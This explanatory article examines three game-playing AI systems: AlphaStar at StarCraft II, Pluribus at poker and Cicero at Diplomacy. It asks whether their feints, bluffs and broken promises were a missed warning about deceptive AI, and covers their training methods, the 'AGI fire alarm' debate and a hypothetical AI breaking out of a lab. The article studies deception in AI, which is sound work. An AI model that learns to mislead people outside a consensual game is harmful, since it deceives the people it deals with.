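# AlphaStar, Pluribus and Cicero: Game-Playing AI That Feinted, Bluffed and Broke Promises, and Why It Caused Little Alarm

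## What were these three systems, and what would make them a warning?

AlphaStar, Pluribus and Cicero are AI systems that learned to play three games of hidden plans at or above the level of expert humans: the video game StarCraft II, six-player poker, and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced Cicero on 22 November 2022. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022). VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described it that day as an "early demo". By February 2023, Wikipedia's *ChatGPT* recorded how quickly the chatbot had drawn attention. Cicero, which had talked dozens of human players into alliances, thus had about a week in the news before anyone could try ChatGPT.

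The other two systems are older. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented AlphaStar on 24 January 2019. Its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the system had beaten two professional players 5–0, first Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then, on 19 December 2018, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. In these matches AlphaStar was allowed to play only one of StarCraft II's three armies, on a single map, and to read the positions of all visible units directly, without moving a camera as humans must. A prototype that did have to move the camera lost an exhibition match to Komincz. DeepMind then spent most of the year removing these allowances. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* on 30 October 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported that AlphaStar, playing online under an anonymous account, had reached the top league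 with all three armies and stood above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Noam Brown, of Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, and Tuomas Sandholm, also of Carnegie Mellon, published their work on Pluribus in *Science* on 11 July 2019, between those two dates. Their paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of thirteen who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet), with a standard error of 25. The margin of error is wide, but the win rate is very high for this form of poker.

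*Science* also published the Cicero paper online the day Meta AI (2022) announced the system. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than double the human average, and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Why games, and how machines learn them

Researchers have used games to test AI for decades because a game has fixed rules and a clear result, is easy to repeat, and has human players who have devoted their careers to it. This lets a laboratory measure fairly precisely how good its system is. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. After each success, researchers looked for a game with features the previous one lacked. In chess and Go, both players see the whole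 board and nobody speaks. StarCraft hides most of the opponent's army. Six-player poker hides the other players' cards and has five opponents, where the usual research version has one. Diplomacy has seven players who talk in private and cannot get far without allies. Each of these features makes a game more like ordinary human dealings and gives players more to gain by misleading someone.

Two training methods matter here. In supervised learning, a system studies examples of the right answer, such as records of human games, and learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out, receives a reward for outcomes such as wins, and does more of whatever led to the reward. An early success was TD-Gammon, a system IBM researchers built in 1992 that learned backgammon by trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. The designers of a reinforcement learning system choose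 the reward but not the behaviour, so if a feint (a move that suggests an attack the player does not mean to make) wins more games, the system can learn to feint without anyone programming it to.

A system usually practises through self-play, in which it improves by playing copies or past versions of itself. This gives it an endless supply of opponents at about the right level. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the method's best-known flaw. A program that favours rock will lose to a newer version that favours paper, which will lose to one that favours scissors, which will lose to one that favours rock. The program appears to improve at each step but ends up where it started. One remedy is to make each new version play a mixture of all the earlier ones.

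Poker and StarCraft are games of imperfect information, meaning that players cannot see everything relevant. A StarCraft player has to send out scouts to learn what the enemy is building, and a poker player cannot see the opponents' cards. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a poker player who holds the best possible hand. If the player bets in that situation *only* with the best hand, the opponents learn to fold whenever the bet comes, and the hand earns very little. Players therefore also bluff, which means betting with a weak hand. A bluff wins money directly if the others fold, and it also keeps opponents calling when the player's hand is strong.

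Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, has a standard account of how to play well in such conditions. A two-player zero-sum game is one in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss; one-against-one StarCraft is an example. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors it consists of choosing each option at random with probability 1/3. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Against an opponent who plays this way, always choosing rock earns on average

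(1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = 0,

and paper, scissors or any mixture of the three earns zero as well. Always playing rock, by contrast, loses every round to anyone who notices. In a two-player zero-sum game this protection is general: a player who follows an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither side.

The guarantee does not hold with more players. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but infinitely many such arrangements exist, and if each player works out a different one, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans at six-player poker rather than to find an equilibrium. The theory fits Diplomacy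 even less well, because a player needs partners. A system that has practised only with copies of itself learns what a copy would agree to, which may be a poor guide to what a person would agree to.

Cicero also needed a language model, a neural network trained on text to predict words, which lets it write. A separate part of the system made the plans, and the language model wrote messages based on them. In Meta AI's example, Cicero plays France and has a plan that involves England's help. Given that plan, the language model might write, "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

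### Attention without alarm

These systems attracted attention. Two of the most prestigious journals in science published papers on them, and general magazines followed. Inverse covered AlphaStar's rise to the top league. NYU Tandon's *No limit* quoted Julian Togelius, a researcher on games and AI, as saying that going from two poker players to six was "actually a big deal". Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* ended with Brown's hopes for uses in cybersecurity, fraud prevention and self-driving cars.

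All of that is attention, and a system can receive a great deal of it while causing almost no alarm. From here on, alarm means concern about danger expressed by the public, the press or officials. The developers' own announcements show the general tone. Meta AI opened with a list of past triumphs that included "Pluribus out-bluffing the best humans in poker". DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's training method, which looks for a system's weaknesses, might help make AI safer in fields such as energy. At the end of its largely celebratory announcement, Meta AI did write that goal-directed dialogue raised hard problems in aligning AI with human intentions, but it treated them as a research topic and offered Diplomacy as a safe place to study them.

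A warning is an observation that should raise a reasonable person's estimate of later danger, whether or not anyone reacts to it. Smoke in an empty building is a warning even though nobody is there to see it. The muted reaction to the three systems therefore doesn't settle whether there was reason for alarm, and an outcry wouldn't have settled it either.

### The fire alarm that never rings

A little over a year before AlphaStar's debut, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such event would produce general alarm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire.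 In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. On Yudkowsky's reading, people in a group look calm so as not to seem panicky, and each takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

He argues that a fire alarm breaks the deadlock by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, and can leave without looking foolish. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. He claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do) will give no such signal. There will be warning signs, but he says this smoke is "always going to be arguable".

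Games are Yudkowsky's main example. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, so any success can be put down to the task. When Deep Blue won at chess, observers mostly learned that chess doesn't require very general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different because its methods looked more general, and he changed his expectations. But he conceded that anyone could still say Go had turned out to be easier than it looked. People could say the same about bluffing. Brown and Sandholm estimated that computing Pluribus's core strategy would cost about $144 at cloud prices, which readers could take as proof that bluffing is a shallow trick or that it is alarmingly cheap.

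The prediction has held up fairly well. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as feats that people had proposed as signs that AGI was close, and notes that machines have achieved them without most people drawing that conclusion. It also distinguishes a fire alarm, which would show that AGI is near, from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, which would show that AGI is dangerous. Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about how near AGI is, whereas the three game-playing systems matter more as possible warning shots. Only part of his argument applies to them, because people may be embarrassed to look frightened by either kind of sign, but the difficulty of guessing how many breakthroughs remain matters only for judging how near AGI is.

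Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the analogy itself. Grace (2021) pointed out that fire alarms do not reliably empty buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well; the person who was alone got up to investigate, but those surrounded by actors stayed where they were. She also argued that societies do not usually wait for an alarm. They respond to most dangers through "accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", helped by a few people willing to look silly early. She accepts that the fear of embarrassment slows this process but denies that it stops it. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of her essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that alarms may well be rare and that this is the problem, because nothing then creates common knowledge in time.

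The disagreement affects what evidence to look for between 2019 and 2022. If Yudkowsky is right, most people would have stayed calm whatever the three systems did, so we can learn almost nothing about the systems from that calm. If Grace is right, a real warning should have had some visible effect even without an uproar, such as a few people speaking up or an argument being easier to make in 2023 than it had been in 2018.

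### What would count as a missed warning

The definition of a warning can be put more exactly with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in the light of evidence. Let D be the claim that advanced AI will deceive people in seriously harmful ways, and E the behaviour observed in a game. Then

odds of D after seeing E = odds of D before × P(E if D is true) / P(E if D is false).

Everything depends on the last fraction. Take someone who starts out at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If any competent poker program would bluff, whether or not advanced AI is going to be dangerous, the fraction is 1 and the estimate should not move at all. If a system misled people although its makers had tried to prevent it, and that is twice as likely in the dangerous world, the odds become 2 to 9 and the estimate rises to about 18%. (The figures are invented; the point is how little the mere fact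 of a bluff does by itself.)

So the case for a missed warning needs behaviour that the rules of the game do not fully explain. It would be stronger if the behaviour went against the designers' wishes, misled people who had not agreed to be misled, or came from methods that developers were about to use outside games. It would also be stronger if AI systems with real tasks later misled people for the same underlying reason, that training rewarded a result and misleading someone was a way to get it. The games would then have shown the mechanism early. People must also have been able to recognise the evidence at the time. Yudkowsky cautions that signs that look obvious in hindsight were once lost among many others. In 1901, two years before his own aeroplane flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay proposed asking researchers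 in advance what their personal fire alarm would be. A prediction recorded before 2019 that a bluffing or promise-breaking machine would be a bad sign is stronger evidence than similar claims made afterwards, however many people make them.

Several findings would support the opposite view, that there was no warning to miss. The systems may have done only what the rules encourage every player to do, against opponents who expected it. Some of what looked like deceit may have been a change of plan or an error. The skill may not have carried over outside the game, and later trouble may have had another cause. Anyone who had long assumed that a capable machine would bluff whenever bluffing helped it win had no reason to change their mind when Pluribus bluffed. Even people deeply worried about AI could therefore have been right not to be alarmed in July 2019.

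## How did AlphaStar win at StarCraft II, and did it learn to feint?

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game in which two players build and fight without taking turns. Each starts with a base and a few workers, who gather resources. The player spends these on more workers, buildings, research and soldiers, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Spending on one thing leaves less for the others. A second base brings in more resources later, but a player who builds it early has a weaker army in the meantime and is easier to attack. Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in battle "micro", and a professional does both at once, giving several commands a second.

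StarCraft II has three armies, called races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), each with its own units, and no mix of units beats all the others. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

A "fog of war" covers every part of the map that a player's own units and buildings can't see, which makes feints possible. A player who spots a few soldiers near one entrance to the base can't tell how many stand behind them or where the rest of the army is. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for AI Impacts (Korzekwa, 2019), lists "crafting ploys to deceive the other players" among the things humans do when they play.

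### From human replays to a league

AlphaStar's training began with imitation. DeepMind trained a neural network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% to predict each player's next action from what that player could see. It then refined the network on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, or learning from wins and losses, AlphaStar already had a large stock of human tactics and ranked above 84% of human players.

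The network takes in everything it has observed in the game so far and outputs one action, specifying what to do, with which units, where, and when to take the next observation. Unlike chess programs, it does not simulate future moves before acting. Any plan it has is implicit in the sequence of its actions.

DeepMind then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This was difficult because the reward arrives only after thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it handles them badly and loses, so it goes back to ground units and never finds out how good aircraft can be. To deal with this, DeepMind kept the agent close to human play throughout training. It penalized the agent when its choices drifted far from those of the imitation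 network, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a build order (the order in which a player makes buildings and units) drawn at random from the human records.

The human data mattered a great deal. In a simplified experiment, with one map and only Protoss, the researchers rated different versions of the system on the Elo scale, where higher numbers mean stronger players. The version with all the human data scored 1,540, while the version with none scored 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent.

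The remaining problem was choosing training opponents, because plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. In the simplified experiment, plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best alternative (rated 1,519 against 1,540). But its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the alternative.

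An even mixture of all past versions wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats. DeepMind therefore weighted the mixture. The chance that agent A meets a past player B is

f(P(A beats B)) / the sum of f(P(A beats C)) over all candidates C,

where f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ and p sets how strongly the weighting favours hard opponents. Suppose an agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 1 the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it meets them about 7%, 36% and 57% of the time. An opponent it always beats has a weight of zero and drops out.

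DeepMind also added sparring partners, called exploiters, and named the whole population the league. The "main agents", one for each race, were trained to beat everyone in it. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players chosen by the formula, and 15% on past exploiters and old versions they could no longer beat. A "main exploiter" is trained to find a weakness in the current main agents. Once it beats all of them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a copy and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network. "League exploiters" are trained to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat. An exploiter can rely on a trick that would fail against most opponents, because its purpose is to make the main agents learn to counter it. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the simplified experiment from 1,540 to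 1,824. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

### The two tests

In December 2018 the professionals played an earlier version of AlphaStar, from a league that had run for only 14 days. Wünsch was not at his best because he is a Zerg professional and had to play Protoss. In PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*, he placed himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but would not claim professional level. Komincz, who played a week later, was a Protoss specialist and among the ten strongest in the world.

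Each man faced a different agent from DeepMind's league in every game. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* describes how this frustrated Wünsch, who adjusted to one agent's habits only to meet another's. Over a five-game match, a player can learn a human opponent's habits. The 10–0 result is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaStar would have fared once people had got used to it.

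DeepMind kept the ten wins secret until the January broadcast, when Komincz won his live game against the camera prototype by harassing the agent's base with a warp prism, a flying transport. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that a single Phoenix, a fighter aircraft, would have stopped it. The agent sent three Oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units, to follow the warp prism. Korzekwa suspected that the agent lost mainly because of the camera and too little training, since it had trained for only half as long as the agents that had beaten Komincz. But he couldn't rule out that all the agents had such weaknesses and that Komincz had finally found one.

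The second test removed most of these doubts. From July 2019, players on StarCraft's European server could opt in to facing AlphaStar in ordinary ranked games, without knowing which opponent it was. AlphaStar did not know who it was playing either. It no longer had the allowances of the first test, and it played on four maps against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. DeepMind tested it at three stages of training but had to end the middle round early, after 50 games, because players had identified the account. It spread the last round over several accounts.

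In that round AlphaStar won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg, which adds up to the 61 wins in 90 games against high-ranking players that Scientific American reported. The 99.8% figure means that AlphaStar's rating was higher than those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server, nearly all of whom it never played. The best professionals were still ahead. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues computed a rating for Wünsch from his own recent games and got 6,334, which is above AlphaStar's 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. They also note that the test did not measure how AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses.

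### Speed or strategy?

The January broadcast led to headlines such as Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive*, while StarCraft players argued about whether the matches had been fair. By November, after the ladder test, *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) reported a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won through very fast and accurate control.

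In January DeepMind had claimed the opposite, attributing the wins to better decisions. As evidence, its announcement gave each player's average actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of speed, which was 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. Five days later DeepMind clarified that Wünsch's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, which register many actions at one press, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's.

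DeepMind capped AlphaStar's average speed over set periods, which still allowed faster bursts. According to Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, AlphaStar could not exceed 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over fifteen or 300 over a minute. But 600 APM over five seconds is 50 actions, and AlphaStar could take all 50 within two seconds, a rate of 1,500 APM. Viewers spotted bursts of 900 and even 1,500. Irpan thought people felt cheated because DeepMind had presented the match as a fight within human limits, and they then watched AlphaStar do something no human could.

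Korzekwa went through the replays to see what the actions were for. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than he did (180 against 270) and had a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But Komincz reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved little. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, and nearly every action there was a precise order to a unit. Korzekwa then examined 15 more replays of professionals playing each other. They often hit 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. In every game AlphaStar won against Komincz, its combat peak was nearly 500 or higher.

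He cautiously concluded that speed probably won the matches. He had judged by eye which moments counted as combat, his software misplaced some events by a few seconds, and he says he is not an expert player. But the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error wouldn't erase it. It also doesn't depend on the view of the whole map that AlphaStar had in all ten of its wins, which made it easier to direct several fights at once.

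For the ladder test, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, including camera movements. (The game's own counter can show up to three times as many, because it may register selecting a unit, giving an order and choosing a target as separate actions.) Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's average speed was slightly above that of its human opponents, but its peaks were far below theirs. Playing as Protoss, it peaked at 587 effective actions a minute, against 1,814 for the humans. These figures do not separate combat from the rest of the game, so they can't settle the point Korzekwa raised. Still, the highest peak he found in the ladder replays he looked at was 380 APM, outside combat. Wünsch, who by then was advising DeepMind and who co-authored the *Nature* paper, said that AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman.

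Earlier StarCraft programs issued tens of thousands of actions a minute and still lost to good amateurs, so speed alone was not enough to win. DeepMind also varied the speed limit in its simplified experiment. Halving the limit barely changed the agent's rating (1,536 instead of 1,540), and removing it made the agent worse, possibly because the agent then focused on fine control at the expense of varied strategies. Those ratings come from games against other agents, though, so they don't show how much a human opponent would have gained from a slower AlphaStar.

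Irpan admired AlphaStar's judgment of when to advance and when to pull back, and in one game it ran three groups of Stalkers (mobile Protoss units) in simultaneous hit-and-run attacks on Komincz's army. But it also did things that experts thought foolish. PCGamesN listed repeated attacks up ramps, an unprotected base entrance and far more workers than usual. Some of this worked because it was unfamiliar. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, that AlphaStar may have won partly by "out-surprising" its opponents. On the ladder it sometimes walled itself into its own base, and it often stuck with a failing plan. The LessWrong commenter complained that the ladder agents rarely scouted and could not react properly to what their opponents were doing.

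AlphaStar thus seems to have had many good openings, many of them human in origin, and excellent judgment in a fight, but a poor grasp of what its opponent was up to. That weakness matters for feints, because a feint works only if the opponent responds to it.

### Where the feint claim comes from

The claim that AlphaStar feinted is best known from *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues of AI systems that mislead people. They write that AlphaStar's game data show that it learned to "dispatch forces to an area as a distraction" with no intention of attacking there, and that this helped it to "defeat 99.8% of active human players". They cite the *Nature* paper for the ranking, but only a 2019 Vox article by Kelsey Piper for the feint.

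Piper's article appeared with the January broadcast. The blogger pbokelly (2019), in *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, quoted its opening on 25 January. That passage describes how complicated the game is and how AlphaStar won all but one of its matches, but it doesn't mention a feint. Any feint described later in the article would be a journalist's account of the games, not game data. A bigger problem is that an article from January 2019 can only cover the eleven games against Wünsch and Komincz. The agents that later outranked 99.8% of players came from a new league, which DeepMind started from imitation networks without reusing any agent from the earlier experiments, so they had to relearn any tricks the January agents had discovered for themselves.

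The accounts by people who built the system or studied its games offer little evidence that it learned to feint. Vinyals and colleagues describe the training and results at length and never mention feints. The closest thing in DeepMind's January announcement is a strategy of sacrificing two Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers, but this is a real attack that works without deceiving the opponent. The hit-and-run attacks that Irpan enjoyed split the opponent's attention, but each group was actually attacking. Korzekwa, who studied the replays closely for his work on speed, describes no feint by AlphaStar. In a discussion under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the fan site TL.net, one StarCraft player credited AlphaStar with working out flanking and several other manoeuvres more or less by itself, but said it had failed to learn any consistent way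 of reacting to what an opponent did.

The clearest diversion in the eleven games came from a human player, Komincz. He kept sending his warp prism, and the agent responded the same way every time, which another poster on TL.net identified as the problem.

None of this makes a feint unlikely. Humans feint, and AlphaStar began by copying nearly a million of their games. Reinforcement learning would then have favored whatever helped it win. Feints could also have been encouraged by a separate part of the system that estimated who was winning during training. It could see both players' observations, although the playing agent saw only its own. If a few soldiers drew the enemy army to the wrong side of the map, that estimate could have improved at once, long before the game ended, making the agent more likely to repeat the move. An exploiter that found such a trick would also have forced the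 main agents to learn to deal with it.

### Telling a feint from an abandoned attack

If a replay shows AlphaStar sending troops towards one base, then turning them round and attacking somewhere else, it may have feinted, or it may have begun a real attack and changed its target after seeing strong defences. We could ask a human player which it was, but a replay contains only commands, and AlphaStar produces one action at a time without recording where it will attack next.

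Park and colleagues' definition of deception avoids part of this difficulty because it does not depend on what AlphaStar intended. They count behaviour as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* draws a related distinction between ruses that a system learns by trial and error and deception that works by modelling how the victim reasons. An AlphaStar feint would be a learned ruse, because the system has no explicit model of its opponent. It would also have to involve more than hiding the army. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* separates "denial", which conceals information, from presenting misleading information, and StarCraft's fog of war constantly conceals information from both players.

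But the definition still requires a pattern, and evidence that the behaviour worked because it created a false belief. A single striking moment in a broadcast can't provide that. Feints are especially hard to identify in AlphaStar's play because it was so good at breaking off fights. Wünsch praised how precisely it chose when to engage and withdraw. A player like that will abandon many real attacks, and some of them will look like feints to a spectator.

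A careful count could distinguish feints from abandoned attacks. A feint works only if the opponent sees it, while a real attack usually does better unseen, so a feinting agent should send its small force where enemy units can spot it. In a feint, the main army should already be on its way to the real target when the decoy turns back, whereas in an abandoned attack it changes direction after the retreat. The pattern should recur over many games, and more often than in the human games that AlphaStar copied. A laboratory with access to the system could also retrain it against opponents that never respond to threats. If the manoeuvre then disappeared, AlphaStar had probably been using it for its effect on opponents.

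DeepMind published the replays of both tests, so outsiders could do the counting, but Park and colleagues report no count. On this evidence, AlphaStar may well have feinted, but the claim that its game data demonstrate this remains unproven.

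## How did Pluribus learn to bluff?

Pluribus certainly bluffed. A complete record of a poker hand includes the cards, so we can see when a player bet heavily on a weak hand, whereas it is hard to tell from a replay whether AlphaStar feinted. Brown and Sandholm also published their method in detail, so we can trace where the bluffs came from.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares five face-up cards with the rest of the table. Players bet in four rounds, first before any shared cards appear, then after three are dealt together, after the fourth and after the fifth. On their turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet so far) or raise by any amount up to all of their chips. If everyone else folds, the remaining player takes the pot, whatever cards they hold. Otherwise the best five-card hand wins. In the Pluribus experiments,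 every player began each hand with $10,000 in chips, and two of them had to make opening bets of $50 and $100.

### Why six players are harder than two

Libratus, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. Like other champion programs for two-player games, it aimed for an equilibrium strategy, which in such games protects a player from losing on average.

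An equilibrium is much harder to compute with six players than with two. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time once a game has three or more players, and according to Brown and Sandholm, the best complete method can handle only a handful of strategies per player, far fewer than poker has. In *Noam Brown*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown put the size of the two-player game at about 10¹⁶¹, and the game grows exponentially with each extra player.

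In six-player poker, even a perfectly computed equilibrium would not protect the player who used it. When two people play, whatever one loses through a mistake goes to the other. With more players, one person's mistake can take money from a second player and give it to a third, so someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose. The players may also have settled on different equilibria, as in the Lemonade Stand Game. Brown and Sandholm used methods for six players that come with a guarantee only for two.

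### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned by a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. It started by playing at random in all six seats. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and worked out what each alternative would have earned. Unlike a human player, it could work out how the other players would have responded, because it was playing their hands too.

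The regret for an action is the amount by which it would have done better than the current strategy:

regret = value of the action − average value of the current strategy.

The program adds up these regrets over many hands. The next time it reaches the same situation, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's total regret, counting negative totals as zero.

Suppose a player with a weak hand can either bluff or check (stay in without betting), and starts by doing each half the time. Checking always earns 0. In the first practice hand a bluff would earn 60, because the opponents fold too often. The strategy's average value is therefore 30, and the regrets are 60 − 30 = 30 for bluffing and 0 − 30 = −30 for checking. Only bluffing has a positive total, so the player will bluff every time. But the opponents are learning too. They start to call, and a bluff now loses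 50. The invented figures develop like this:

| Practice hand | Value of a bluff | Total regret for bluffing | Total regret for checking | Chance of bluffing next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +60 | 30 | −30 | 100% |
| 2 | −50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 3 | −50 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

If the opponents then go back to folding too much, bluffing becomes profitable again and the program bluffs more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium. With six players it may not, but there is still a weaker guarantee that, in the long run, the program does as well on average as it would have done with the best single fixed strategy against the same opposing strategies.

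The regrets from the early, random hands are a problem because they stay in the totals. Brown and Sandholm reduced their influence by giving later rounds of practice more weight. After 100 rounds, the first round makes up 1/100 of the total weight if every round counts equally, but only 1/5,050 if round 2 counts double, round 3 triple and so on.

They also had to shrink the game. Pluribus considers between one and 14 sizes of raise at a time, since a bet of $201 is hardly different from one of $200. After the first betting round, it sorts similar hands into 200 groups and treats those in each group alike. Practice on this smaller game produced a complete but rough strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, the basis for the $144 estimate.

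### Looking ahead during play

Pluribus relies on the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. From the second round on, it searches for a better strategy for the hand it is playing.

A chess program looks some moves ahead and then estimates how good the resulting position is. This method goes wrong in poker. Brown and Sandholm show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice hidden. If the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will choose at random, rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero. The first player then sees no reason not to choose rock every time, and an opponent who notices can win by choosing paper.

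Pluribus therefore allows for players changing their style. Where its search stops, every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, can choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, the program multiplies every probability of folding by five, then rescales all the probabilities so that they total 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the folding version folds about 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%. The search now rates a plan poorly if it works only against one style of play, because the opponents can switch to another. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) calls this choice of continuations the key technique in Pluribus and says it keeps the search from being too optimistic. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the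 search early cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

The search also has to keep Pluribus's bets from giving its cards away. A player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands. Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every possible hand, then plays the one it has. For each player, including itself, it estimates how likely each hand would seem to an outside observer who had seen only the betting. It updates these estimates with Bayes' rule, assuming everyone plays as it would. If it planned to bet heavily only with strong hands, the simulated opponents would fold every time, and the search would find that betting heavily with some weak hands too earns more.

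### Why bluffing is correct play

We can work out how many weak hands to add in a simple case. Suppose that all five shared cards are on the table, two players remain and the pot holds P. One player bets B, with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The other has a middling hand, which beats a bluff and nothing else. Calling wins P + B if the bet is a bluff and loses B if it isn't. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

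q(P + B) − (1 − q)B = q(P + 2B) − B.

Folding earns 0. The second player is therefore indifferent between calling and folding when

q = B / (P + 2B).

With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, this is 100/300, or one third. Zolotow (2019) gives the same rule in words in *Thoughts on Game Theory*, a column for poker players, and applies it to a half-pot bet, where the answer is one quarter.

Now suppose the bettor is equally likely to have the unbeatable hand or the worthless one, with P and B still at 100. A bettor who never bluffs bets only with the unbeatable hand, so the opponent learns to fold to every bet. The bettor then wins 100 in half of the hands and nothing in the rest, an average of 50 per hand.

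A bettor who also bluffs with half of the worthless hands makes one bluff for every two strong bets, which is the right share. If the opponent always folds, the bettor wins 100 in three quarters of the hands, an average of 75. If the opponent always calls, the bettor wins 200 in half of the hands and loses 100 in a quarter, also an average of 75. Bluffing with *every* worthless hand brings the average back down to 50, because the opponent can call every time.

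The extra 25 comes from the strong hands, which now earn 150 on average because the opponent can no longer fold safely. The bluffs themselves only break even, because against an opponent who calls half the time, they win 100 as often as they lose 100. The mathematics magazine Plus demonstrates the need to bluff in a game with only an ace, a king and a queen. Each player puts in £1, and one of them may bet another £1. By the formula, a quarter of that player's bets should be bluffs, so if they always bet with the ace, they should bluff with the queen one time in three.

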